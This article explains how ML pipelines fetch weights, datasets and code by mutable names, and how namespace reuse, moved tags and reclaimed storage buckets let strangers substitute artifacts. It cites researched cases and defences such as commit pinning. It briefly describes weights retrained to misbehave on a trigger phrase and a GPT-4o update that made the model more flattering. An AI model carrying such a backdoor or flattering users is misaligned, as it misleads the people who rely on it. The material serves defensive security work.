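# Mutable names and the integrity of model weights and datasets

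## How pipelines fetch weights, datasets and code by name

A machine learning pipeline is a program, or a chain of programs, that trains, tests or runs a model. Most pipelines download the model and other files from a public website when they start, using short names that the developer wrote into the code, much as ordinary software downloads its libraries from a package registry. These files are called artifacts, and they may be weights (the numbers a model learned in training), configuration, datasets or Python code. A public site that hosts repositories of models and datasets is called a hub. Hugging Face runs the best-known one.

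Loading by name is convenient because a publisher can correct a mistake once, and every user receives the correction without changing their own code. But the bytes a developer downloads depend on what the name refers to at that moment, and someone else usually controls that.

### What a repository contains

Hugging Face gives each model a two-part name, Author/ModelName. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) uses the example AIOrg/Translator_v1, where AIOrg is the namespace, meaning the account of the user or organisation that published the model, and Translator_v1 is the model's own name. The full name refers to a repository, which is a folder of files with a history of every saved change. Git, the version-control system most programmers use for source code, records that history.

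The largest files in a model repository hold the weights and are often gigabytes in size. A small configuration file describes the model's architecture, including the number and width of its layers. The loading software needs this information to put the weights in place. Tokenizer files hold the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into numbered units. Most repositories also have a description page, and some include Python code for architectures that the standard libraries do not cover. Dataset repositories are organized similarly, although some hold only lists of web addresses for the data.

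These folders can change after release. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) examined the change histories of 904 model variants on Hugging Face and found contributors revising model descriptions, dataset handling and the set-up needed to run the models. For one Indonesian language model, activity on Hugging Face stopped after 23 June 2020 and resumed on 22 September, mainly with updates to configuration files and converted weight files. A pipeline that loaded that model by name in August and again in October could have received different files even if its own code had not changed.

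In such a history, a commit is one saved state of the whole repository. Git identifies each commit by a commit hash, a string of 40 hexadecimal characters computed from that state and the history before it. A branch is a label that points to the newest commit in a line of work, so it moves each time someone adds a commit. The usual default branch is `main`. A tag, such as `v1.0`, is a label that a publisher attaches to one commit, normally to mark a release. By convention, a tag stays on the same commit, but Git lets someone with the right permissions delete it and recreate it on another.

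### One ordinary call

Developers typically load a model with `from_pretrained("Author/ModelName")`, a function in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models. The function accepts an optional `revision`, which can be a tag, a branch or a commit hash, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. The basic example in that documentation omits `revision`, as does much published code.

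If the code doesn't specify a revision, the library downloads the latest version on the `main` branch, both for single files and for entire repositories (Hugging Face, *Download files from the Hub*). The short name in the code therefore means "the commit that `main` points to now, in the repository that currently has this name". The hub resolves the name, which means turning it into the particular bytes it stands for at that moment.

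Transformers fetches the configuration file first to get the commit hash as early as possible. This reason is given in a comment in the library's source code, quoted in the opening post of *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum. If the client (the downloading software on the user's machine) doesn't already have the file, it requests the file's details without its contents. The hub looks up `main` and returns the current commit hash, along with the file's size, a download address and an identifier for this version of the file.

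That identifier is a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes how the client uses it. The client keeps downloaded files in a cache on the local disk, with a folder for each repository. In that folder, the `blobs` subfolder holds the file contents under their hashes. The `snapshots` subfolder has a directory for each downloaded commit, where the files appear under their ordinary names as links into `blobs`. The `refs` subfolder records which commit each branch or tag last resolved to. If the contents are not yet on disk, the client downloads them into `blobs`, links them into the snapshot for that commit, and writes the commit hash to the file `refs/main`.

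The same routine then fetches the weights. Transformers builds an empty model from the configuration, loads the weights into it and returns the model. A similar call loads the tokenizer. The client never compares the commit it received with the one the developer tested, because the developer didn't specify a commit.

The forum poster assumed that once Transformers knows the commit hash, it requests all the remaining files from that commit. Another forum member disputes this for files downloaded one at a time. According to this member, the library uses the hash to search the cache, and if the file is missing, it requests the file from the hub using the original revision, `main`. If the publisher updates the repository during a load, the user could then get the configuration from one commit and the weights from the next. The function `snapshot_download`, which fetches a repository in one operation,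 resolves the branch once and takes every file from the resulting commit. This is one forum member's account of the code, not a documented guarantee, but it is a reason not to treat a load by name as a single, consistent snapshot.

### When the client reuses a cached copy

Under default settings, a model already on disk is not safe from later changes at the hub. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* notes that the download function contacts the hub to check for a newer version even when the latest one is already in the cache.

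If `main` still points at the same commit, the client uses the local copy. If `main` has moved but the file is unchanged, its hash is also unchanged, so the client links the existing copy into the new snapshot instead of downloading it again. Hugging Face illustrates this with two commits that have different description pages but share one 321 MB weights file. If the file has changed, the client downloads the new version. In an example from Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, `refs/main` contains the commit `aaaaaa` until a download after an update overwrites it with `bbbbbb`. The older versions remain on disk, but the next load by name does not use them.

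If the developer gives a full commit hash as the revision and the file is already in that commit's snapshot, the client returns the file without contacting the hub. Hugging Face warns that the hash must have all 40 characters, so the seven-character abbreviation that programmers often use does not work.

Several settings override the usual check. With `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` switched on, the client makes no requests and reads only from the cache, raising an error if the file is absent. Even without that setting, Hugging Face notes, the client falls back on any cached copy if a request for file details gets no answer within ten seconds, the default timeout. For individual calls, Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists `local_files_only`, which avoids the download and returns the cached file if there is one, and `force_download`, which downloads the file again even if it is cached.

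Release notes from July 2026, reproduced in *pypi huggingface-hub 1.22.0*, describe a faster `snapshot_download` in the client that stores the list of files belonging to each commit. Repeating the download of a commit already in the cache now takes one network call instead of one per file. That call turns the branch or tag into a commit hash. The developers could store the file list because a commit's contents do not change, but they could not rely on a stored hash for a branch, which may have moved since the last download.

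One line of code can load different bytes on two machines at the same time. A laptop in offline mode may use a months-old copy, while a cloud server that starts with an empty disk downloads the hub's current version. This makes results harder to reproduce and is a bigger problem for security, because someone who tests on the laptop learns little about what the server is running.

### What a substituted artifact can do

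If someone replaces the files behind a name, the replacement can do harm by running code on the machine that loads it or by changing what the model does.

Code execution is the more familiar danger, and for model files it comes largely from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include importing a function and calling it. Loading a pickled weight file can therefore start a program before anyone runs the model. That program has all the pipeline's permissions, which on a training server may include access to private data and cloud credentials. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, relied on pickle for its weight files for years. Since version 2.6, released in early 2025, its loading function has by default accepted only a restricted set of operations, but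 older installations and code that turns off the restriction remain exposed.

Saraf and Balassiano put a substitute model behind a name that Google's Vertex AI platform still offered for deployment. The model included a payload that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can issue commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the environment hosting it. This was a dedicated container with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud, so they did not gain control of the platform. A company that loads the same model directly on its own server may have no such container.

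Attackers can also use custom Python code, which requires no trick with file formats. When Transformers does not include a model's architecture, the publisher can put the necessary code in the model's repository. The library runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. It then downloads the Python files and imports them, which executes their top-level statements. A user may read the code carefully, find nothing wrong and turn the setting on, but without a fixed revision, the setting also allows the library to run any code the publisher or an attacker later adds to those files.

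Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to address the risk that loading a pickle file will execute code. A safetensors file has a short header that lists each block of numbers with its type, dimensions and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out. This removes most of the risk of code execution, but not all of it. The format covers only weight files, so it doesn't affect Python code run under `trust_remote_code`. An attacker who controls a repository can also leave out the safetensors version and supply a pickle file, which the loader may accept unless the developer has required safetensors. The software that reads safetensors files could also have bugs, as with any format.

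Safetensors does not protect against altered behaviour, because the format fixes how the numbers are laid out but does not limit their values. An attacker can take the original model, train it further so that it gives wrong answers on one subject or misbehaves only when a chosen phrase appears, and save the result with the same layer names and dimensions. The file will be valid, load without a warning and run no code beyond what the original ran. Saraf and Balassiano describe a hypothetical model that finds cavities in dental images, and they list incorrect diagnoses among the possible results of a malicious replacement. Datasets carry the same risk, because changed labels or text can affect every model later trained on them. Small files matter too, since a tokenizer with two vocabulary entries swapped will feed the model one word in place of another.

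Altered behaviour is probably the harder of these harms to catch. A monitoring system can detect the network connection that a reverse shell opens, and scanners can search pickle files for suspicious instructions. Altered weights can be noticed only through the model's outputs, and a test will reveal the change only if it happens to include the inputs that the attacker had in mind. A team that moves to safetensors and leaves `trust_remote_code` off improves its security by limiting what bad files can do to its machines, but this doesn't affect which files arrive. To control that, the team would need a way to ensure that the same name always returns the same bytes.

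## What makes a name mutable, and how often names change

Let r(n, t) be what a client receives when it requests the name n at time t, which is either a particular sequence of bytes or nothing (written ⊥). A name is mutable if someone can make it return different bytes later, so that r(n, t₁) and r(n, t₂) are different files. This is called rebinding the name. An identifier is immutable if, once it has returned some bytes, it can only return those bytes or ⊥ from then on.

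A name is mutable if someone can change what it refers to, even if nobody ever has. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) define a related property, stability, in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. A name is stable over some context, such as a period of time or a group of users, if every request within that context gets the same result. A release tag that nobody has moved for ten years has been stable for that period, but it is still mutable if its publisher can move it. Past stability is useful evidence about a publisher's habits, but weaker evidence about an attacker, who chooses when to act.

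The context matters because two people can request the same name at the same moment and get different results. Ristea and Mavroudis list region, account type and gradual rollouts among the causes. This happens mostly with commercial model services. For ordinary downloads, the name and the time are usually enough to determine the result.

### Convention, rule and construction

A release tag keeps pointing to the same code by convention. Git's manual advises publishers who find a mistake in a published version to issue a new version number and leave the old tag alone, because otherwise two people can both have "version X" but have different code. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Linus Torvalds, Git's creator, argued in 2007 that silently overwriting a tag people had already fetched would be a serious security problem.

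In other settings, moving a tag is customary. GitHub, the largest host of source code, has encouraged developers of reusable automation scripts to move their major-version tags so that `v4` always refers to the newest release in the 4.x series. But its security guidance recommends that users pin those scripts to full commit hashes. Someone who sees `v4` in a configuration file can't tell from the label whether its publisher moves the tag.

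Established projects also reuse tags they meant to keep unchanged. In 2025 the maintainers of go-containerregistry, a Google library, deleted the tag `v0.20.4` and recreated it with additional commits. Go users got a checksum mismatch because Go's tools had recorded what the version used to contain. Users whose tools kept no such record would have had no warning. The project had to publish `v0.20.5` and document the earlier version as unusable.

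A host can enforce the convention. GitHub began doing so for some tags in August 2025, when it introduced immutable releases in public preview (GitHub, *Releases now support immutability in public preview*, 2025), and it made them generally available that October. A release on GitHub is a tag with a title, notes and often attached files. When a publisher turns on the setting for a repository or an organisation, GitHub locks the tag of each new release to one commit and blocks changes to the attached files. It also issues a signed record of the tag, the commit hash and the files, which users can check outside GitHub. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025), turning the setting off later does not unlock releases published while it was on.

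The rule has large gaps. It is off by default, and older releases stay mutable unless the publisher republishes them. As Rapaport and colleagues point out, it covers only tags that belong to a GitHub release, so it doesn't protect tags on other sites. It restrains publishers and anyone who steals a publisher's password, but someone with enough access to GitHub's own systems could in principle change what a locked tag returns. Users would then have to rely on having checked the signed record.

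Identifiers computed from content, such as hashes, are immutable. A hash is computed from a file's bytes, so there is no editable record of which file it refers to. If someone changes the file, the new version has a different hash, and the old hash still refers only to the old version. A host could send the wrong bytes for a requested hash, but a client that recomputes the hash would notice.

GitHub offers both types of identifier for the same file. Since June 2025, it has computed a SHA-256 checksum, a widely used content hash, for every file that a publisher uploads to a release (GitHub, *Releases now expose digests for release assets*, 2025). On an ordinary release, the publisher can still replace a file with another of the same name, and GitHub will then show the new file's checksum. Users can detect the switch if they saved the old checksum, but not by checking their download against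 the new one, which will match.

### Who can rebind each name

Pipelines use many kinds of names besides branches and tags. The company that runs the service can rebind any of the names below, so the third column lists who else can.

| Name | Example | Who else can rebind it | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | `main` | Anyone with write access to the repository | Nothing, since branches exist to move |
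| Git tag | `v1.0` | Anyone with permission to overwrite tags | Convention, or a host's rule if the publisher has opted in |
| Account name | AIOrg in AIOrg/Translator_v1 | The account holder, or a later holder of the same name | The host's policy on reusing names |
| Domain | `data.example.org` | The registrant, whoever runs its server, or a later buyer | Renewal of the registration |
| Storage bucket | A named folder on a cloud service | The bucket's owner, or someone who later creates a bucket with that name | The cloud provider's policy on reusing names |
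| Container tag | `model-server:latest` | Anyone who can upload to the image's repository | Convention, or a lock that some registries offer |
| Local-runner model tag | `llama3.2` in Ollama | The model's publisher | Convention |
| Model alias of a commercial API | `gpt-4o` | Nobody | The provider's promises |

Most loads depend on several of these names at once. To resolve tag `v1.0` of AIOrg/Translator_v1, the client relies on the hub's domain, the account name, the repository name and the tag. Anyone who can change what one of these names points to may control what the client loads, even if the other names never change. Never moving a tag therefore offers limited protection if the account later passes to someone else.

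A container is a program packaged with the system files it needs, and many companies distribute model-serving software this way. If the user gives no tag, the usual tools default to `latest`, which behaves much like a branch. Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer, has the same default, so `llama3.2` is short for `llama3.2:latest`. A machine that already has the model keeps its copy until someone downloads the tag again.

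Commercial APIs are different because the customer never receives the weights. The name selects a service, and the provider can change the configuration that runs under that name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of nine common faults in software that uses language models, includes the failure to specify a fixed version. Its example is the use of the alias `gpt-4o`, which OpenAI could point to a newer model, rather than the dated name `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. The weights, built-in instructions and safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and the company withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the model was called GPT-4o throughout, so users couldn't tell which version they were talking to.

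A dated name should always point to the same model, but users have to trust the provider to keep it fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tried to check this using `system_fingerprint`, a code that OpenAI's older interface returns with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 codes from six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, keeping the prompt, settings and account the same. The most stable name, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of answers. The alias `gpt-4.1` returned 223. They conclude that none of the six names consistently pointed to a single configuration.

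This is weak evidence that the models changed, because a code might change with the hardware or the serving software while the weights stay the same. OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes cover. But the result shows that customers cannot use the codes to confirm that a dated name still refers to the model they tested.

### Names that can disappear but not change

On npm, the main registry for JavaScript, a maintainer can sometimes remove a published version, but nobody can upload different code under the same package name and version number. The name and version number together are therefore immutable under the definition, because they return either the original bytes or ⊥. An immutable version can still disappear, as in 2016, when the removal of left-pad, a tiny npm package, broke thousands of builds. Anyone who needs a file to be available in five years has to keep a copy. The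 package name without a version number is mutable, because it normally refers to the newest release.

On PyPI, the main registry for Python, version numbers are mutable in a limited way. One version of a package can consist of several files for different systems, and the installer picks the most suitable one. PyPI has long let maintainers add files to a version they have already published, so a request for version 1.4.2 could return a new file next month even though nobody has altered an old one. Each filename is immutable by PyPI's rule, because nobody can reuse the name of a deleted file.

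Deletion is harmless to integrity only if nobody can reuse the name afterwards. If the host permits reuse, an attacker can delete the original, after which the name returns ⊥, and then publish something else under the same name. GitHub's *Immutable releases* prevents this for the releases it covers. A publisher can delete an immutable release and then its tag, but GitHub won't accept the same tag name again, even if someone deletes the whole repository and creates another with the same name.

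A digital object identifier (DOI), the reference that journals and data archives give to papers and datasets, is mutable despite its reputation for permanence. A central registry maps each DOI to a location, and the owner can update that location, which is why a DOI still works after a publisher reorganises its website. The owner can also point the DOI at a different file or replace the file at the existing location. Ristea and Mavroudis attribute the stability of DOIs to social and contractual commitments. Some archives issue a new DOI for each version of a dataset, but that is their own rule and not a property of DOIs in general. Someone who cites a dataset by DOI can reasonably expect to find the same dataset later, though its exact bytes may have changed.

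### How often Git tags move

Rapaport and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often people rebind names that others treat as fixed. A Git repository does not normally show where a tag used to point, so they compared snapshots from Software Heritage. This archive repeatedly visits public repositories on GitHub, GitLab and other sites and records their branches and tags each time.

In the archive's records up to 8 October 2025, 328.4 million repositories had at least two snapshots. Of these, 45.5 million were Git repositories with usable records and at least one tag. The researchers compared each snapshot with the next. If a tag appeared in both but had a different target, they counted a move, and if it was missing from the later snapshot, they counted a deletion. They also counted a move when a tag disappeared and later came back with a different target. They discarded changes before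 23 February 2016 because a fault in the archive had produced about five million false ones.

They found 10,171,046 alterations in 188,713 repositories, or 0.41% of those with several snapshots and a tag. The median affected repository had three alterations, but the mean was 53.9, partly because some projects deleted tags in bulk. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, removed tens of thousands of tags from its intellij-community repository because they were slowing Git down. That repository and 28 copies of it account for 742,919 deletions.

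Deletions made up 93.85% of the total, and the other 626,008 were moves. In 68.15% of the moves, the source files themselves changed, and more than half of these changes added or removed at least one file. In another 30.19%, the files were identical but the commit was different, for example because someone had rewritten its date or message. The remaining 1.67% changed only the tag itself, mostly from one of Git's two tag formats to the other.

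Moves are a small share of the alterations but are more dangerous than deletions. A deleted tag makes the download fail, and someone has to find out why before the work can continue. If the tag has been moved, the pipeline downloads different code under the version number the developer chose, and nothing prompts anyone to look. Attackers relied on this in March 2025, when they moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used GitHub automation script, to a malicious commit. Git also normally keeps a tag it has already fetched, so developers may not see the move on their own machines.

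Among repositories with more than 500 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), 0.7488% had an altered tag, about thirty times the rate of 0.0248% among those with no stars or one star. The less popular group still accounts for 74.29% of all alterations, mainly because it contains so many repositories. Part of the difference in rates comes from the method, since popular repositories are more likely to have tags and Software Heritage visits them more often, which gives it more chances to catch a change. Even so, a company that used 200 repositories from the most popular group could expect one or two to have had a tag altered at some point in the decade, though the tag was more likely deleted than moved.

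All these counts are lower bounds, because the archive has no record of a tag that someone moves and then moves back between two visits. Visits to quiet repositories can be a long time apart. The data also can't show why anyone changed a tag, and Rapaport and colleagues do not try to separate corrections and housekeeping from attacks. The 426,595 moves that changed source files are therefore a count of failures of the convention, whether malicious or not.

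### What is known about model hubs

The study covers source code, and nobody appears to have made the same comparison for tags on model hubs, where there would be few to compare. Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, looked for tagged releases among about 380,000 models that were on Hugging Face in November 2023 and found them in just over 550, or about one in 700. After they removed tags that did not mark releases in the usual sense, such as `global_step200`, and required at least five releases per model, about 130 models remained. For nearly every model, a user who wants a particular version has to choose between a branch and a commit hash.

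Some publishers put the version in the repository's name instead, for example by ending it in `-v1`. The `main` branch inside that repository can still move, even though the name looks like a fixed version. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models from March 2024 and found a version number in only 6.64% of the names. They also compared file hashes across the commit histories and counted 524,419 changes to the weights, an average of 12 for each model that had any. They call the results implicit versions, because the name doesn't show that the weights have changed.

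That figure is the nearest equivalent to the tag study, but it does not measure how often weights change after people have started to rely on them. It covers each repository's whole history, including the first upload and any files the developer uploaded during training. A model with twelve changes on the day of its release and none afterwards would count the same as one whose publisher replaced the weights every month for a year. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare the weights on `main` at release with those on `main` months later. For most models, the hub's commit history should be enough to do this, without the outside archive that the tag study needed.

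## When a stranger takes over an abandoned or unclaimed name

The publisher, or someone the publisher has given access, normally makes the changes to a repository. But if the account or storage space behind a name no longer exists, and the host lets anyone register the name again, a stranger can register it and change what it points to. The stranger doesn't have to break into anything and may not be violating the host's rules. Careful spelling helps against lookalike names but not here, because the victim's code contains the same name as before.

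### Deletion, and transfer followed by deletion

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, call this attack Model Namespace Reuse. Account names on Hugging Face are unique, but the researchers found that a name becomes available again when a user or organisation deletes its account. Anyone can then register the name and create repositories with the same model names as before.

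They illustrate the attack with the imaginary dental model mentioned earlier, toothfAIry, made by a fictional company called DentalAI. Other developers build DentalAI/toothfAIry into their diagnostic tools. DentalAI later deletes its Hugging Face organisation, and requests for the model fail with status code 404, the web's standard code for "not found". An attacker notices, registers DentalAI, creates a repository called toothfAIry and uploads an altered model. Programs that load DentalAI/toothfAIry start working again, but with the attacker's files. In the notation used earlier, r(n, t) was first the original bytes, then ⊥, and then the attacker's bytes.

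The period of failure gives users some protection. A team that loads the model every day will see the error and probably switch to another model. Code that people rarely run is more exposed, because nobody may see the error before the attacker takes over the name. A machine in offline mode is also more exposed, because it doesn't contact the hub.

A transfer removes this warning. Suppose a second company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. The model's new name is Dentalligence/toothfAIry, but Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name with status code 307. The redirect works on the website and in the programming libraries, so existing code continues to run. It still works after DentalAI's administrators delete their empty organisation. If an attacker then registers DentalAI and creates a repository called toothfAIry, Hugging Face stops redirecting and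 serves the new repository. Code that uses the old name then downloads the attacker's model without an error.

A stranger can also take over a name when its publisher renames an account without deleting anything. In October 2023, Legit Security's *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted* described a similar attack called AIJacking. The company's researchers renamed a test account from `high-rep-account` to `new-high-rep-account` and confirmed that Hugging Face redirected requests for the old name. They then found that a new account could take the old name.

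Developers can check their own code for both situations. After a deletion, both the model and its author's page are missing. After a transfer or a change of account name, the model loads normally, but the request ends up at a different author and the original author's page is missing. The second check is easier to forget because nothing appears wrong.

### Takeovers in cloud catalogues and open-source projects

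Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud services that let customers choose a Hugging Face model from a catalogue and deploy it in a few steps. On Google's Vertex AI, a green check mark next to a model means that Google has verified that it can be deployed there, but not who controls its name today. The researchers looked up each listed model's author on Hugging Face and found several models that still had the check mark even though their authors no longer existed there. They registered one of those authors' names and uploaded a substitute under the old model name. Vertex AI deployed it, which gave them the container access described earlier.

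The same steps worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the Azure endpoint, the service that runs the deployed model. They describe this as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code from both repositories after the demonstrations.

They had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. This gives an attacker less time but may not prevent the attack. Someone could register a name within hours of its deletion, before the next scan, and a scan that only looked for missing authors would then miss the change of owner. The article doesn't describe Google's scan in detail, so it may check more than this. Saraf and Balassiano report no similar change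 at Microsoft.

They also searched GitHub for code that downloads Hugging Face models, extracted the model names and checked whether a stranger could register each author's name. They found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to at least one model whose author's name could be registered. Some projects referred to deleted models and others to transferred ones, which still loaded normally.

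"Thousands" refers to exposed projects, and the only takeovers the article describes were by the researchers. The article also doesn't show how often people run the affected code. Some references were default settings, which matter only when a user doesn't choose a model, and others were in documentation and example notebooks. Both kinds are still worth fixing, because newcomers accept defaults and copy examples, and they haven't used the model before, so they have nothing to compare it with.

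Catalogues can also pass the problem on to people who never use Hugging Face directly. Kaggle, Google's site for data science, offers thousands of models that come from Hugging Face, and the researchers found several whose original names were open to reuse. Users get the attacker's model if the catalogue fetches the files after the takeover, either because it downloads them each time a customer deploys the model or because it refreshes a stored copy. They get the original if the catalogue serves a copy it made before the takeover. Customers usually can't tell which method a catalogue uses.

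### Hugging Face's rules on reusing names

A hub could prevent this attack by never releasing a used name, much as GitHub blocks reuse of the tag of a deleted immutable release. Legit Security suggested in 2023 that Hugging Face retire old names. Hugging Face replied that it already had a mechanism for popular ones. According to The Information, the company said it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models and datasets after a rename.

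Legit Security found gaps in the mechanism. Hugging Face had no public archive of old names, so the researchers took lists of models from the Wayback Machine, which stores past versions of websites. They requested each model under its old name. If the request was redirected, the model had moved, and they checked whether the old account name had changed. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and probably missed others, because the Wayback Machine had not saved every page.

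One of these accounts was `ai-forever`, previously `sberbank-ai`, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. The researchers were able to register the old name, and Hugging Face manually blocked it only after they reported it. One automated pipeline can download the same model thousands of times, so the download count doesn't establish The Information's claim that hundreds of thousands of developers' apps relied on these models. The count does suggest that a mechanism meant to protect popular names should have easily protected `sberbank-ai`.

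Two years later, Saraf and Balassiano could still register the names of authors whose models Google and Microsoft were offering to customers. They wrote that the risk remained after they had discussed it with Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. The retirement mechanism may not have covered deleted accounts, or these models may have been below a threshold that Hugging Face has not made public.

Hugging Face does not appear to have published a rule on reusing deleted names, or to have announced a change since the 2025 report. In a March 2025 copy, its *Repository Settings* page explains who can rename or transfer a repository but doesn't mention reuse. In *How to change your username*, a 2026 thread on the company's forum, a member who is not on the staff found a promise in the current documentation that the old address of a renamed or transferred repository will redirect, but nothing on whether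 Hugging Face reserves an old account name or for how long. This is weak evidence about what the company does internally, but it suggests that a publisher who plans to delete or rename an account has no public guarantee about what happens to the name.

Hugging Face does not remove inactive accounts or give their names to other people, according to a reply on its behalf in another forum thread, *Claiming inactive username*. If this is still the policy, a model whose author has stopped using the site is not open to this attack, and a publisher who transfers models can protect its users by keeping the old account open and empty. In the imaginary case, Dentalligence would only have had to leave the DentalAI organisation in place.

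When someone renames a repository, GitHub usually redirects the old name to the new one. The redirect stops working if the owner creates another repository with the old name, which GitHub's *Renaming a repository* advises against. But if the renamed repository holds a reusable automation script, GitHub doesn't redirect calls to the script at all, and workflows that use the old name fail with an error. Users have to update their code immediately, but they don't go on using a name that somebody else might later control. A model hub could apply the same rule to repositories that contain Python code, though many pipelines would break whenever a company renamed itself.

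### What a full commit hash changes

Hugging Face advised Legit Security to pin a revision, so that the download fails if someone takes over the name. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend pinning. With a full commit hash, the client requests that exact commit from the repository that currently has the name, and a repository created by a stranger doesn't contain it. The table shows what happens at each stage if the client has no cached copy.

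| State of the old name | Load by name alone | Load with a full commit hash |
|---|---|---|
| Account deleted, name unclaimed | Fails | Fails |
| Model transferred, redirect working | Current files from the new owner's account | Original files from the new owner's account |
| Name taken, stranger's own files uploaded | Stranger's files | Fails, because the commit is missing |
| Name taken, original history uploaded with a malicious commit added | Stranger's files | Original files |

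An attacker who takes over the name can't give a malicious commit the expected hash, because different files produce a different hash. A tag doesn't offer this protection, because the new owner can create a tag with the same name and attach it to any commit. Hugging Face needs the full hash, so developers shouldn't use one as short as the 16-character placeholder in Saraf and Balassiano's sample code.

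The last row of the table is less obvious. Anyone who cloned the repository before its deletion can upload its history to the new one, and an attacker might do this to make the new repository look genuine. The files and history are the same, so the commit hashes are too, and a pipeline pinned to an old commit will load exactly what it loaded before. The attacker can add a malicious commit and move `main` to it, but this affects only people who follow `main`. Someone with good intentions could use the same method to restore a model its author had deleted.

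In that situation, the pinned user gets the right files from a repository that an attacker controls. The attacker can delete the repository, so the pin protects the files' integrity but not their availability. The user also relies on the hub to return the requested commit, because the pin is host-resolved and the client doesn't recompute the commit hash. That reliance is reasonable against this attack, because the attacker has an ordinary account and no control over Hugging Face's servers.

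How much the pin helps also depends on what the developer does after the load fails. If the publisher transferred the model, the developer can change the account name in the code to the new owner's and keep the same commit hash. If the publisher deleted it, the developer needs a copy from somewhere else. But the quickest ways to clear the error are to remove the `revision` setting or replace the hash with the newest commit on `main`, and both load the attacker's files. A missing commit can also have innocent causes, such as a publisher rewriting the repository's history, so the developer may not suspect a takeover. The error is therefore a good reason to check who owns the account.

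Customers of a catalogue may be unable to pin a model to a commit, because the platform makes the request to Hugging Face for them, but the platform could pin it instead. If Google had saved each model's commit hash during verification and requested that commit at every deployment, the substitute in the Vertex AI test would have failed to load. A daily scan would complement pinning, because it flags a missing author before any customer tries to deploy the model.

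### Abandoned storage buckets

Many projects publish files from a cloud storage bucket instead of a repository. Amazon's S3 is the best-known service of this kind. By default, no two S3 customers can have buckets with the same name at the same time, but when a customer deletes a bucket, another customer can claim its name. Links to the old bucket then lead to the new one. Strangers can take over expired web domains in a similar way, which matters most for datasets made of links.

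In November 2024, researchers at the security company watchTowr began looking for references to S3 buckets that no longer existed. They concentrated on buckets that governments, large companies and major open-source projects appeared to have used. They registered about 150 of the names for just over $400 in total, according to watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* (February 2025). They logged who requested which files but returned no malicious ones.

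The buckets received more than eight million requests in two months from the networks of government agencies in several countries, military organisations, banks, universities and large companies. The requests were for software updates, programs, virtual machine images (complete copies of a computer's disk) and templates for setting up cloud systems. More than a million, spread over several buckets, were for files that list the components a build tool should download. Anyone who had registered these names could have responded with their own files.

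The total overstates the number of potential victims, since one machine may request the same file many times a day and some requests come from automated checkers. For example, watchTowr describes one logged request for a virtual machine image as coming from a user building a machine, but the client was identified as a "box verifier", which suggests a routine check that the link still worked. The researchers also matched requests to organisations by network address, which shows where a request came from but not what the organisation would have done with the file. Some cases are still hard to dismiss, such as servers that appeared to process payments for a major card company and were requesting an unsigned tool for managing virtual machines.

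The study also suggests that an abandoned name can remain dangerous for years. Emscripten's developers removed one of the buckets from the widely used compiler's documentation in March 2015, and watchTowr still received requests for an installer from it. The removal doesn't show exactly when the developers gave up the bucket, but it suggests they did so years before those requests. Almost 3,000 network addresses requested update information for Houseparty, a social network that had closed in 2021.

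watchTowr doesn't report requests for model weights or datasets, so its numbers can't be used to estimate the risk to machine learning pipelines in particular. The closest case is an installer connected with Anaconda, a Python distribution popular among data scientists. Documentation for a programming tool told users to download the installer from an address that joined an Anaconda domain to Amazon's. watchTowr couldn't tell whether Anaconda had ever owned that bucket or whether the address was a typing mistake that other sites had copied. If it was a mistake, the name was never abandoned, because nobody had claimed it in the first place.

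A bucket address has no commit hash to pin, but a developer can save a hash of the file and check each download against it. Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs, supports this check, but its entry for the application GitUp once pointed to one of the abandoned buckets with the check switched off. If the entry had included a hash, Homebrew would have rejected any replacement file.

Some clients in the study were safe because their software checks signatures. Linux machines were still requesting updates from a bucket that an antivirus company had left behind. They did so through apt and yum, two standard installation tools that accept only files signed with a key they already trust. watchTowr controlled the bucket but didn't have the key, so it could have made the updates fail but could not have delivered a malicious one.

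AWS agreed to take over nearly all of the names that watchTowr had registered and keep them out of circulation. This protects people who still use links to those names, but it doesn't change the rule that let watchTowr register them.

### A bucket name registered before its user needs it

An attacker can also claim a name before its intended owner does if software generates the name predictably, which is called bucket squatting. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) reports a case from Unit 42's research on the Vertex AI SDK for Python, the library developers use to work with Vertex AI from their own code.

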